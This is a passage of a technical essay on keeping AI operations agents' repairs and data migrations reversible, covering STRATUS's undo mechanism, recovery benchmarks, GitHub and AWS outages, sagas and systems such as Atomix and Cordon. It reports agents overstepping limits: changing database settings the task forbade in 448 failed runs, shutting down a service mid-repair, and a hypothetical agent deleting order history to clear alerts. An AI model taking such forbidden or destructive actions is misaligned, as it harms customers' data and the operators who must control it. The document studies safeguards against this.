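| STRATUS without retries | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |

On a set of 13 problems, STRATUS solved one more when it could retry than when it had a single attempt, and another six when it also undid each failed repair before retrying. This is probably because a failed repair leaves the system harder to fix. The set is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but a gap of six problems is hard to dismiss. Undo doesn't replace a capable model, though, since STRATUS with the smaller GPT-4o-mini solved three problems and took almost an hour on each.

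On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 50.0% of 18 problems and the benchmark's own agent solved 9.2%. This result is weaker than it looks because in eight of the problems, the injected fault disappeared when the failing pod restarted. The fault-injection program did not recognise the new pod. STRATUS restarted the pods one by one until the problem was gone. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work in real systems, especially for lasting faults such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. In AIOpsLab, however, they found that STRATUS's successful repairs had dealt with the trigger or the cause of the fault.

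### What the no-regression rule does not cover

The proof compares severity only before and after an attempt, but customers also experience what happens in between. In the rejected example, the agent shut down a service and doubled the severity before the undo agent intervened. STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and at least five times on over 30%, so a company would have to accept several such episodes in one incident.

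The proof also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. This is realistic for settings in Kubernetes, which keeps a description of each resource and can return to an older one. But the description of a database server does not contain the customers' orders, and restoring it does not recall a message the application has already sent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their undo is not enough to reverse some changes, and that their rules for blocking destructive commands may miss some.

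Another assumption is that nobody else makes changes. The lock controls STRATUS's own agents but not the on-call engineer or the company's deployment tools. Suppose the agent changes a service's settings at 14:12, an engineer corrects an unrelated line at 14:14, and the undo agent restores the 14:12 version at 14:15. The engineer's correction disappears without an error message. The company can reduce this risk by freezing deployments during an agent's attempt and making the undo tool stop if the resource has changed since the agent last touched it.

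Even with no other writer, severity can change for reasons unrelated to the repair. If a second fault starts during a good repair, severity may rise, and the undo agent will then reverse the repair. If an unrelated problem clears up during a bad repair, the undo agent may leave that repair in place. Measuring for longer would help, but the agent would also have to hold the lock for longer.

For a company that cares about its data, the most serious gap is that the severity formula has no term for lost or corrupted records. Suppose the retailer's disk fills up, which sets off four alerts and stops the shop. An agent frees space by deleting the order history from before this year. The alerts clear, customers can place orders again, and severity falls to zero, so the rule lets the deletion stand. STRATUS would probably catch an obvious file deletion, but its filter might miss a database command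 that removes old rows.

A company could fix this by giving a failed data check infinite severity, like a crash. The check might require that the number of past orders never falls, or that every payment still has an order. If the severity were finite, clearing enough alerts could outweigh any data loss. Someone has to write these checks for each database, and they will sometimes block a legitimate deletion. That is acceptable because such deletions are rarely urgent during an outage.

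### How well agents repair systems now

Tests from 2026 use newer models and harder faults. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one failure at a time, including hardware faults and combinations of faults. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made faults overlap for an hour. The table compares both with the test by Fu and colleagues. The scores measure different things, so a higher score on one test does not mean a better agent.

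| Test | Who ran it | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | University researchers, some of whom also built STRATUS | 90 problems | 78.5% repaired (STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6); 60.7% both diagnosed and repaired (Claude Code with the same model) |
| Incident-Arena | Abundant AI, a second company and academic researchers | 20 problems, one hour each | 64.3% repaired within the safety rules (GPT-6 Astra) |
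| SRE-Marathon | Researchers in Toronto and Hong Kong | About 60 overlapping faults | 41.3 points out of 100 (Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5) |

Clark and colleagues attribute STRATUS's high repair rate to undo and retry. But when they added noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, the rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's stayed at about 76%. They observed that agents tend to pursue the first plausible anomaly they find, which may be noise. Noise can also change the severity score during an attempt, but nobody has tested how much of STRATUS's drop this explains.

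Without noise, STRATUS repaired 61.5% of the problems it had misdiagnosed, averaging 3.8 attempts, compared with 1.9 after a correct diagnosis. Trial and error is acceptable for a restart or a changed setting, but much riskier for a database. In one SREGym problem, a disk returned occasional read errors, but STRATUS and Claude Code attributed the errors to the application in every run and never suggested examining the disk. If a real disk were failing, each wrong repair would allow more time for data loss.

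Results for databases are worse. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a 2026 test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. In their own test of eight models, going from the lowest reasoning level to the highest raised the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost per run. In 448 of the 1,948 failed runs, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change, which a company can prevent by limiting the agent's credentials.

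SRE-Marathon divides its points equally among linking alerts to the right fault, locating the cause and repairing the fault. The winner, Keep-agent, used fixed rules to group the alerts and called a language model once per run. A set of fixed rules with no language model came second, with 33.5 points. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

That figure probably makes agents look worse than they are. Each fault lasted only four to 12 minutes, about six were active at once, and the agents ran every two minutes on two models with a budget under $8 a run. The same test gives better evidence about harm, because Tian and colleagues also measured how much customers suffered when nobody acted. In seven of the 19 combinations of method and model, customers fared worse with the automated operator than without it, by as much as 50%. Each figure averages only three runs,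 so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but several were above 20%.

The figures from real operations are larger and harder to interpret. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that the agent serves more than 3,000 internal services and has processed over 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without people. Four months earlier, in April, Microsoft had reported just over 35,000 incidents handled autonomously in nine months. Half of 1.5 million would be about 21 times that number. Wider use may explain some of the increase, but Microsoft may also have changed how it counts, and "up to 50%" is a maximum, not an average.

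The reported savings are also hard to reconcile. In March, Microsoft put them at over 20,000 engineering hours a month, but the April figure was over 50,000 hours for all nine months. Both can be true only if most of the savings came near the end of that period. None of these announcements includes the number of repairs that failed or made an incident worse. An incident that an agent closes as a false alarm may also count the same as a restored database.

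Published research has a similar gap. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026) classified 1,003 studies of cloud reliability and related subjects by the type of evidence they used, and only 15.8% used production data or a production system. The percentage is approximate because a language model classified the studies from their abstracts. A company deciding how much to let an agent do will find its own record of accepted, reversed and harmful attempts more useful than any of these figures.

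### Failover and two sets of writes

The team can throw away a restored copy that turns out to be bad. A mistaken failover is harder to reverse, because customers start writing to the new site immediately. If the old site is still accepting writes, the two databases diverge, which engineers call a split brain. Suppose both of the retailer's sites last recorded order 88,200. The eastern site then assigns number 88,201 to a customer in Boston, and the western site assigns it to one in Seattle. Both customers have bought the last lamp in stock. Replacing either database with the other would erase a real order.

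This usually starts with a broken network link. An unreachable server looks the same from outside as a dead one, so the failover system promotes a replica while the original is still working.

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes an incident that involved no AI. At 22:52 UTC, maintenance on network equipment cut the connection between GitHub's main East Coast data centre and its East Coast network hub for 43 seconds. GitHub managed failover with a program called Orchestrator, which ran copies at several sites and required a majority of them (a quorum) to agree on decisions. The copies on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud could still reach each other, so they formed a majority and moved the primary databases to the West Coast. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications started writing to the West Coast databases.

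The eastern databases held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the west. One of the busiest clusters had 954 of them. The west was meanwhile taking new writes that the east did not have. GitHub wrote that this had gone on for "nearly 40 minutes" when its database engineers began investigating, but the timeline puts the start of their investigation at 23:13, only 21 minutes after the failover. In either case, GitHub could not switch back without losing one set of writes or the other.

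GitHub decided to keep the western writes and accept a longer outage. Its engineers had already frozen deployments at 23:07 to prevent further changes. They saved the logs containing the stranded eastern writes, loaded backups onto new servers in the east, let those servers catch up with the west and then switched back. This resembles the order of steps described earlier, and it preserved the evidence needed to reconcile the two sets of writes. GitHub practised restores daily but had never rebuilt a whole cluster from backup, and the multi-terabyte copies took hours to download and load.

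At 06:51 engineers expected to finish in two hours. The primaries were back in the east at 11:12, but the replicas did not catch up until 16:24, partly because users in Europe and America had started work and were adding new writes. GitHub ended the incident at 23:03, after 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the connection had been broken. It reported no loss of user data, though it dropped about 200,000 webhook messages (automatic notifications to other systems) that had waited too long in the queue.

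### Fencing, quorum and waiting

The most direct protection against a split brain is fencing, which blocks the old primary from accepting writes before a new one is promoted. The failover tool can revoke the old server's credentials, block its network access or turn it off. A more robust method gives each new primary a higher number than the last, and storage rejects any write that carries a lower number. This works even if the old primary resumes later without having received notice that it was replaced.

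Fencing can delay recovery. If the tool can't reach the old site, it can't confirm that the old server has stopped, and going ahead risks having both servers accept writes. A retailer should usually wait, at least until a person has tried another way to reach the site. Fencing also doesn't recover writes that hadn't been copied to the new site when the link broke, so GitHub would still have had to reconcile some of them.

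Quorum addresses a different risk, that two failover systems each promote their own primary. With three voters in three places, only one side of a broken network can have two votes. GitHub's quorum worked as designed, but the result was still bad because the vote determined only which site could take over, not whether that site had all the data or whether the applications could work with databases there. Applications in the east became too slow because each database call had to cross the country. GitHub later planned to stop Orchestrator from promoting databases in another region.

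A quorum also depends on a correct list of voters. In October 2020, engineers at GitHub (2020) added new machines too quickly to a cluster running ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates other systems. The machines elected a second leader and in effect formed a second cluster, which contributed to an incident that lasted two hours and 32 minutes. An agent that replaces servers should therefore change one voter at a time and confirm that there is only one leader before changing the next.

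The least disruptive remedy is a short wait before failover. If GitHub had required 60 seconds without contact before failing over to another region, the 43-second break would have ended first. In a real disaster, the rule would have added less than a minute to the interruption. Even a two-minute wait would fit within the retailer's 30-minute RTO.

### Old checks and repeated switching

AWS's outage in October 2025 began with automation that relied on an outdated check. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two programs maintain the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. The first, the planner, writes plans that list which servers should receive traffic. Three copies of the second, the enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Before applying a plan, an enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the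 one in use.

On the night of 19 October, one enactor passed this check and then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, a second enactor applied a much newer plan everywhere and started a clean-up of old plans. The slow enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old plan at DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia. The clean-up process deleted that old plan based only on its age, many generations behind the newest, which removed all the network addresses in it. The automation could not repair the resulting state, so engineers repaired it by hand.

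An agent is more exposed to this problem than an enactor. It may read the state of a replica, write a plan, wait 50 minutes for approval and then act on what it read at the start. The tool therefore has to repeat the check as part of the change, for example by moving traffic only if it still goes to the server named in the plan. Likewise, a clean-up tool has to check whether anything still uses an item rather than rely on the item's age.

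DynamoDB's own trouble lasted from 11:48 p.m. until 2:40 a.m., but restoring it set off further failures. The system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to re-establish contact with all of them at once, and its requests expired before it could finish. The retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the managing machines. An agent that switches traffic back should let it in gradually to avoid a similar overload.

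Failover then made the outage worse. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, test whether each server is healthy. New servers had started before their network settings arrived, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed these tests. The system repeatedly removed the equipment and put it back, which overloaded the health checks and triggered automatic failovers that removed more working capacity. Engineers noticed the problem at 6:52 a.m. and turned off automatic failover at 9:36, which returned the healthy equipment to service.

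AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., 14 hours and 32 minutes after it began. It also says operators restored the last affected clusters of Redshift, its data warehouse service, at 4:05 the next morning, so the disruption could have lasted up to 28 hours for those customers. AWS disabled the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

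Such a limit helps because removing a server adds load to the others. Suppose six servers can each handle 100 requests a second and customers send 450. If a false alarm removes one server, the other five can still handle the load. If it removes two, the remaining four can handle only 400 requests a second, so they slow down, fail their own health checks and are removed as well. A limit of one removal at a time would prevent this collapse, but it would also keep a second server in use when it really has failed.

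The same principle applies to an agent that can start failovers. The retailer could allow the agent one failover per incident, require 30 minutes of stable service before failback and leave any further switch to the on-call engineer. The failover tool has to enforce the limit, because an agent that restarts after an error may have no record of its earlier failover. Engineers also need a way to turn off the agent's failover permission without stopping anything else. AWS left its own automatic failover off for about four and a half hours, until the servers behind it were stable.

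## Moving data so that each step can be reversed

Companies also give agents work other than recovery, such as moving orders to a new database or running the nightly pipeline that turns sales data into reports. This work can destroy data as thoroughly as a bad restore. It takes hours, changes several systems and often sends data to other companies, so an agent that stops halfway can leave old and new data mixed together.

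### Copy, verify, switch, wait, delete

The safe order for a migration is to copy the data, verify the copy, switch the readers to it, wait, and only then delete the source. As long as the source exists, the company can correct a mistake without losing records, although the correction takes time.

Suppose a marketplace moves 40 million order records, about 200 gigabytes, to a new store. An agent starts the copy in 4,000 batches of 10,000 records. At 5,000 records a second, copying takes about two hours and 13 minutes. If customers place 100 orders a minute, about 13,300 more arrive in that time. The copying program therefore has to save the current position in the change log before it starts, and afterwards apply every later change to the copy.

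To verify a copy, it is safer to compare checksums for every batch in both stores than to compare record totals or check a sample. A checksum is a short number derived from the batch's contents. Totals can match even when data is missing: if a retry copies one batch twice and the program skips another, both stores can hold exactly 40 million records while 10,000 orders are missing. A sample can also miss errors. If the copy damaged one record in 10,000, then 4,000 records are wrong, but a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). Comparing all 4,000 pairs of checksums requires reading 200 gigabytes, which takes about 33 minutes at 100 megabytes a second.

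Programs that only read data, such as search pages and reports, should switch to the new store before the programs that write orders. While the shop still writes to the old store and a program copies each change to the new one, reversing the switch only requires pointing the reading programs back at the old store. Once the shop writes to the new store, a program must copy each change back to the old one, or the old store will be out of date within a minute.

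The wait has to be long enough for every job that regularly uses the data to run at least once. A report that runs on the first of each month can go 31 days between runs, so 35 days is safer than 30. At $100 a terabyte, keeping the old store costs about $20 a month. After the wait, a different identity should delete the old store, as with the retailer's damaged database.

### Publishing only after checks

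Users of a nightly pipeline cannot wait 35 days for its results, so it needs a quicker version of the same order. The pipeline writes new data to a staging area that readers do not use, and publishes the data only after it passes the checks.

Apache Iceberg is an open format for storing very large tables as files. According to Apache Iceberg's *Maintenance*, each write creates a new snapshot of the table, and users can roll the table back to any valid snapshot. *Branching and Tagging* describes two kinds of named reference to these snapshots: branches, which move forward as programs write to them, and tags, which normally stay on one snapshot. In an example from Apache Iceberg, a pipeline writes to an audit branch that lasts a week, a separate program checks the data, and a "fast-forward" command then moves the main branch to the checked version.

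Publishing this way takes about as long for a billion rows as for ten, because it only changes which snapshot the main branch points to. It works only if nobody has written to the main branch in the meantime. If someone has, the agent should redo its work on the newer data and run the checks again.

Iceberg's snapshots cover one table at a time, but most pipelines write to several. Suppose a pipeline updates the marketplace's orders, calculates each seller's revenue from them, and then calculates payouts from the revenue. If it fails after the first step, readers see new orders beside old revenue and payouts. Each table is valid by itself, so nothing looks broken, and the next payment run may pay sellers the wrong amounts.

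*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Bauplan prevents this in its lakehouse, a system that stores tables as files and lets many programs query them. Each change creates a commit, which records which snapshot every table was on at that moment. When a pipeline starts, GitLake opens a temporary branch for it. If every step succeeds, GitLake merges the branch into the main one, and readers see all the new tables at once. If a step fails, the main branch stays unchanged, and engineers can examine the failed branch. If an agent drops a table, the earlier commits that list it remain, so an engineer can restore the table from one of them.

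Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco wrote in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (November 2025) that companies had rarely, if ever, used agents on production lakehouses. Eight months later, Sheng and colleagues reported that Bauplan had run millions of jobs across hundreds of thousands of branches, that 95% of branches took no more than about 80 milliseconds to create, and that about ten merges in 100,000 conflicted. Three of the six authors work at Bauplan, and the paper does not give the share of jobs that agents ran. A merge without a conflict can still publish wrong data, because a conflict only means that two people or programs changed the same thing.

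Sheng and colleagues also used a formal model to search for sequences of steps that break a rule, and found a way around their own protection. After a pipeline fails, its branch stays open with new orders and old payouts. A second agent can branch from it, do unrelated work and merge the result into the main branch, publishing the half-finished tables as well. Banning branches on branches would prevent this, but it would also stop an agent from fixing the failed step and continuing from there. A narrower rule might be to refuse any merge that contains commits from a failed run until the whole pipeline has run again successfully.

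The design suits agents because they can experiment on branches while people decide what to publish. But the paper's sample code merges automatically once the checks pass, so people can be sure of reviewing a merge first only if the company denies the agent permission to merge. At Bauplan's peak rate of hundreds of thousands of new branches a week, people could not review every branch. Reviewing 200,000 branches at one minute each would take 83 people working 40 hours a week. Most merges will therefore depend on automatic checks, and people should probably review only those that affect payments, customers or other companies.

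Those checks should use the data itself where possible. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) presents a data analysis agent that saves only validated steps and keeps failed attempts out of both its files and its memory. Its validation relies partly on the model's confidence in its own decisions and code. That may help with an open-ended analysis, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand, but a checksum is better evidence for order records.

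### How expiry ends the ability to go back

Old snapshots take up storage, so Apache Iceberg recommends expiring them regularly. Expiry removes a snapshot from the table's history, and Palantir's *Iceberg table retention* warns that nobody can roll back to it afterwards. Dremio's *Expiring Snapshots of Apache Iceberg Tables* adds that expiry immediately deletes the files that only that snapshot used.

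The example in Iceberg's maintenance guide expires snapshots that are more than a day old. This can leave much less than a day to notice a mistake, because a snapshot's age is counted from when it was created, rather than from when it was replaced. Suppose a pipeline rewrites the price table every evening at 18:00, and the clean-up runs at 02:00. On Friday an agent's change to the pipeline fills the table with wrong prices. By 02:00 on Saturday, Thursday's good snapshot is 32 hours old, so the clean-up removes it, eight hours after the mistake.

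Friday's run overwrote the whole table, so the old prices existed only in Thursday's snapshot. If the run had only added rows, the old files would still be part of the current table, and an engineer could delete the added rows.

A tag protects a snapshot from this clean-up. Starburst's *Apache Iceberg tagging brings point in time bookmarks to your data lakehouse* suggests tagging a known good state before a large migration. According to Tabular's *Creating Branches and Tags*, Iceberg keeps tags and branches indefinitely unless someone sets a limit, so forgotten ones prevent old files from being deleted and add to storage costs. A marketplace could tag the state before each agent-run migration and keep the tag for 90 days.

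An agent that can delete tags or run the expiry command can still make a data change irreversible, so these permissions should stay with the people who control backup retention. Deleting the storage bucket also deletes every snapshot in it.

### Sagas

Branches and snapshots reverse changes inside one system, but a migration may also involve a payment provider, a search index and a delivery company. A database handles a small group of changes as a transaction, in which either all of them take effect or none do. To guarantee this, it usually locks the records involved, which is impractical for a migration that would keep orders locked for two hours.

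Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long job into short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and giving each one a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system then guarantees that it will run one of two sequences:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

If the job fails after step *j*, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The order matters in STRATUS for the same reason.

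A compensating transaction reverses only its own saga's change instead of restoring the old data. In their airline example, suppose a flight has 100 bookings. A saga books a seat, which makes 101, and other customers book four more, which makes 105. If the saga then fails, the compensating transaction has to subtract one and leave 104. Writing back the original 100 would erase the other four customers' bookings. An undo that restores recorded values, like the one in STRATUS, carries the same risk.

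Continuing after a failure is sometimes better than undoing the completed steps. Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe save-points, from which a saga can resume. If the marketplace's copy fails at batch 3,100 of 4,000, undoing 3,099 good batches would be wasteful, so the program should clear the unfinished batch and continue from there.

Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that a saga's last step needs no compensation if it also ends the saga, because nothing can fail after it. The irreversible step therefore belongs at the end. In a migration, that step is deleting the source. If a job has two irreversible steps, only one can come last, so a failure between them leaves the job permanently half done.

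Sagas also release each step's results before the whole job has succeeded, so others can act on data that the saga later withdraws. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* treats this as the main case for compensation. Its method corrects the original change and keeps the database consistent, without undoing the work of anyone who read the changed data. If an agent published a wrong price and 50 customers bought at it, compensation corrects the price and keeps the 50 orders. The company still has to trace those orders and decide what to do about them. If the data has gone to another company, correcting it also depends on that company's cooperation.

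Compensation can also fail. The airline may refuse a cancellation an hour before departure, or its system may be down. The saga then can't finish all its steps or undo the completed ones by itself. Systems usually retry the compensation for a while and then call a person, so a compensation has to be safe to run twice. Subtracting one booking isn't safe to repeat unless the airline can recognise the second request as a duplicate.

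A saga's compensation code must also be available after a crash. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing it in the database by the time the step it undoes is ready to commit. They assumed that programmers had written the steps beforehand. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the system around it has to save each undo command and its details, such as a booking number, outside the model's context. It should save the command before the step runs, then add any details that only the step's result contains.

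### How Atomix decides when an action becomes final

Sagas repair effects that have already happened. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also delays some effects until the agent's work is complete. The system sits between the agent and its tools, and a small adapter for each tool specifies what the tool accesses and the class of its effects. These classes resemble the ones used to decide permissions, but Atomix uses them to determine when each action takes place.

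| Effect class | Example | While the agent works | If the work succeeds | If the work fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Reserve a hotel room | Atomix makes the reservation | The reservation stands | Atomix cancels it |
| Bufferable | Write a local file | Atomix stores the change | Atomix writes the file | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Send a confirmation email | Atomix holds the email | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

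Suppose an agent books a trip. Atomix opens a transaction and gives it an epoch, a number that shows its place in the order of work. It reserves the hotel and flight immediately because the agent needs real confirmations to plan the rest. It holds the confirmation email and tells the agent the message is queued. Throughout, it records every resource the agent reads or changes.

When all the calls have returned or stopped, the program running the agent seals the transaction. This fixes the list of resources, and Atomix aborts the transaction if a late call would add to it. Atomix needs the complete list to detect whether two agents have interfered with each other.

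Atomix next checks whether earlier work on the same resources could still arrive. For each resource *r*, it keeps a number called the frontier. The program running the agents may raise the frontier to *e* only when every transaction on *r* with an epoch below *e* has finished. A transaction *T* with epoch *e*(*T*) can commit, or become final, only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*)

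where *R*(*T*) is the sealed list of resources. Suppose transaction 41 changes the address on an order and transaction 42 cancels the same order. Even if 42 finishes its calls first, it has to wait, because the order's frontier stays at 41 until transaction 41 is final. Agents working on other orders do not wait.

Waiting does not help if the agent planned transaction 42 using old information. Atomix therefore checks whether any data the transaction read has since changed. If so, it aborts the transaction and lets the agent try again. A company can add its own check here, such as whether the trip is within budget. If every check passes, Atomix applies the stored changes and sends the held messages.

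If the transaction aborts, Atomix discards everything it was holding and runs the compensations in reverse order. It labels each result so that people can find any effects that remain. An effect is "clean" if the compensation worked, "unresolved" if it failed or left a cost, and "leaked" if an irreversible action had already happened. A "partial commit" means one of several irreversible actions succeeded and a later one did not.

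Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated customer service tasks for a shop, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and made 30% of tool calls fail. They counted a task as clean only if the agent completed it without duplicates or half-undone changes. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%), while six of the seven alternatives finished at most two each (0–7%). The seventh, checkpoint replay, restores the agent's saved state and runs the work again. It finished 16 tasks (53%), which is statistically indistinguishable from Atomix's result. Without faults, Atomix finished six of ten tasks, so many of its failures probably had little to do with recovery.

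The gap also depends on the task. In a test on simulated websites, again with 30% faults, Atomix finished 57% of tasks cleanly, checkpoint replay 53%, and an older combination of locks, a log and rollback 48%.

The methods differed more in the tests with messages. In 500 trials, the work failed or became invalid, so no email should have been sent. Atomix sent none, checkpoint replay sent 200 and sagas sent 400. In a matching set of trials where the emails should have been sent, Atomix sent all 500. Two older methods did equally well but needed about 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

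All this depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately put email in the wrong class, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out. In a separate test, describing a tool's resources too narrowly produced 66 conflicting results in 200 trials. Describing them too broadly risked only delays, so listing the whole table is safer when an engineer is unsure which records a tool touches.

Atomix cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. If it releases a payment and then fails to release the email about it, it can only record that the payment went out and the email did not. Outsiders can also see reversible actions, such as the hotel reservation, before the transaction is final. The prototype runs as a single program. Mohammadi and colleagues intend each transaction to cover one phase of an agent's work. A migration would need several transactions,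 so the company would still have to plan their order.

### What Cordon and Robust Agent Compensation add

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also holds outgoing messages, in an "outbox", and adds a check of the whole task before anything becomes final. Suppose an agent reads an error log that contains a password, then posts a summary of it to a chat channel. The summary may reveal the password. Cordon records which results came from which earlier ones, so it can stop the message even if no single step broke a rule. It also makes file changes in a separate copy first, and can block a clean-up that deletes more files than a set limit.

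In 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped every harmful effect in time, while a set of stand-ins for existing protections, such as rules for individual tools and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14. The comparison favours Cordon because the rules it enforces also helped define what counted as a violation. Cordon's separate copy is also a poor fit for a large migration, because Cordon copies the working folder before running a command and the wait grows with the amount of data. A lakehouse branch avoids this wait because it copies nothing at the start.

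Cordon handles crashes more cautiously than most agent programs. If it crashes after sending a message, it resends the message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. If it cannot determine how much of a command ran, it leaves the task for a person to review.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to be added to agents that companies already have. RAC logs every tool call outside the model. A tool's description can name the tool that undoes it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". When a call fails, RAC retries it, looks for an alternative and, if neither works, runs the undo tools in reverse order. It then reports to the agent what it has undone. RAC does not hold messages back, so it offers less protection than Atomix or Cordon against emails sent by mistake.

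If RAC finds no undo tool for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because raising an error for every such tool would interrupt harmless actions, such as printing text on a screen. But RAC then also treats a payment without a listed refund as harmless. A company that uses RAC should therefore list every tool without an undo and decide whether each one is harmless. If a compensation fails, the published procedure stops, leaves the earlier steps in place and reports an error to the user.

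In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking failed by design, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, while an ordinary agent failed all three. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a more capable model, RAC failed all three. Three runs are too few to compare models. In most of its tests, RAC used a language model to guess which tool undoes which, so for important data, engineers should write down these pairs themselves.

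### Repeated requests after a restore

Checkpoint replay sent 200 invalid emails because it reran work that had already affected things outside the system. An idempotency key prevents such repeats only if the repeated request carries the same key as the original.

An agent restored from a state saved before it sent a request has no record of that request, so it writes a new one, often with a new key and slightly different wording. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't reliably prevent this, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

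Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with the agent program Claude Code, running the Qwen3-32B model, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated transfer numbers. After the agent made a transfer, the researchers restored the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The bank carried out the transfer twice in all ten restored runs, even though its check worked as designed, and never did so in ten runs without a restore. The test is small and uses one model, but the difference is too large to be chance.

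Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks, the programs that developers use to build and run agents, and found reports of related problems in every one. CrewAI users reported repeated emails, and n8n users reported repeated charges. Google warns in the documentation for its own framework that rewinding an agent does not undo its effects on other systems. None of the 12 guarantees that an outside action happens exactly once. The survey counts complaints, some of which involve no restore, so it shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it happens.

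As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose a program that keeps a record, outside the agent, of every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the record. If the new call means the same as an old one, such as a payment of the same amount to the same person with a different number, the program returns the old answer without acting. If the meaning differs, the program blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new line of work. Zheng and colleagues have not built this yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. For example, a second $500 transfer to the same person could be a repeat of the first or the next month's rent.

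*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution that needs no such judgement. The research system, separate from Rubrik's similarly named product, restores an agent's files and its memory of the conversation to the same moment. It reads earlier steps from a log instead of running them again, so it cannot repeat their outside effects. But it cannot undo anything the agent sent after that moment. The agent receives a summary of its earlier attempt, which might not mention what it sent.

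A more dependable method is for the program that holds the agent's credentials, rather than the model, to build the key from facts about the job, such as the migration's number, the recipient and the purpose. A notice to the delivery partner about a new address in migration 17 would then get the same key as before, however the restored agent words its request. If the agent has a good reason to send a second notice, a person can approve a new key. This method needs a list of purposes for each kind of message, which is realistic for a planned migration but harder for an agent with open-ended work.

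Some receivers do not accept keys, and others discard them after a while. In those cases, the program should check whether the action has already taken effect before repeating it, for example by looking for a restored database labeled with the incident's number. The same precautions help if someone deliberately rewinds an agent to make it repeat an action.

### A failure after 40 million records

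The marketplace's migration combines these methods. The agent starts copying on Saturday at 22:00 and finishes at 00:13. By 00:50, the program has applied the new orders and all the checksums match. At 00:55, the framework saves a checkpoint of the agent. At 01:00, the agent tells the delivery partner that orders are now available at a new address. It switches search and reports to the new store at 01:05 and the refunds service at 01:20. The shop still writes its orders to the old store.

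The refunds service stops working. Its queries take too long because the new store lacks an index, a sorted list that speeds up searches. The copied data is correct, so no checksum could have revealed the problem. A minute later the agent crashes, and the framework restores it to the checkpoint from 00:55. The agent now has no record of the notice, so it writes another one.

The program that sends messages builds the same key for the new message as for the first notice, so it detects the repeat, discards the new message and returns the partner's original reply. It also discards an announcement to sellers that was due to go out once the migration succeeded. Neither message has left the company, so neither needs correcting.

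Next, the recovery program points the switched readers back at the old store, starting with the refunds service, then reports and search. This takes seconds. The old store is complete because the shop never stopped writing to it.

The partner's case is harder because its system acted on the notice within minutes and collected 1,200 open orders from the new address. The migration plan assumed the partner would only read data, but its system also wrote to the new store by marking each order as collected. The old store still shows those orders as uncollected. If the marketplace sends a correction immediately, the partner's system will return to the old address, find the orders and perhaps ship every parcel twice.

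The recovery program therefore pauses the partner's access, copies the 1,200 marks to the old store, and only then sends the correction under its own key. Someone should also phone the partner, because the marketplace cannot see whether the partner's warehouse has printed labels or copied the orders.

| Effect | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Second notice and announcement to sellers | Discarded before anyone receives them |
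| Switched search, reports and refunds | Reversed by restoring the old settings |
| 1,200 collection marks in the new store | Compensated by copying them to the old store |
| First notice to the partner | Compensated with a correction |
| Labels and records at the partner | Left for a person to settle with the partner |
| Copy of 40 million orders | Kept for another attempt, or discarded after the partner confirms |

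The program deletes the copy last because otherwise the readers and the partner would be requesting orders from an address that no longer worked. If the correction fails, perhaps because the partner's system is down until 06:00, the program should retry it with the same key, alert a person and leave the copy in place until the partner confirms the change.

Keeping the copy also saves work. If it keeps applying changes from the old store's log, an engineer can add the index on Sunday, rerun the checksums and resume without copying 40 million records again.

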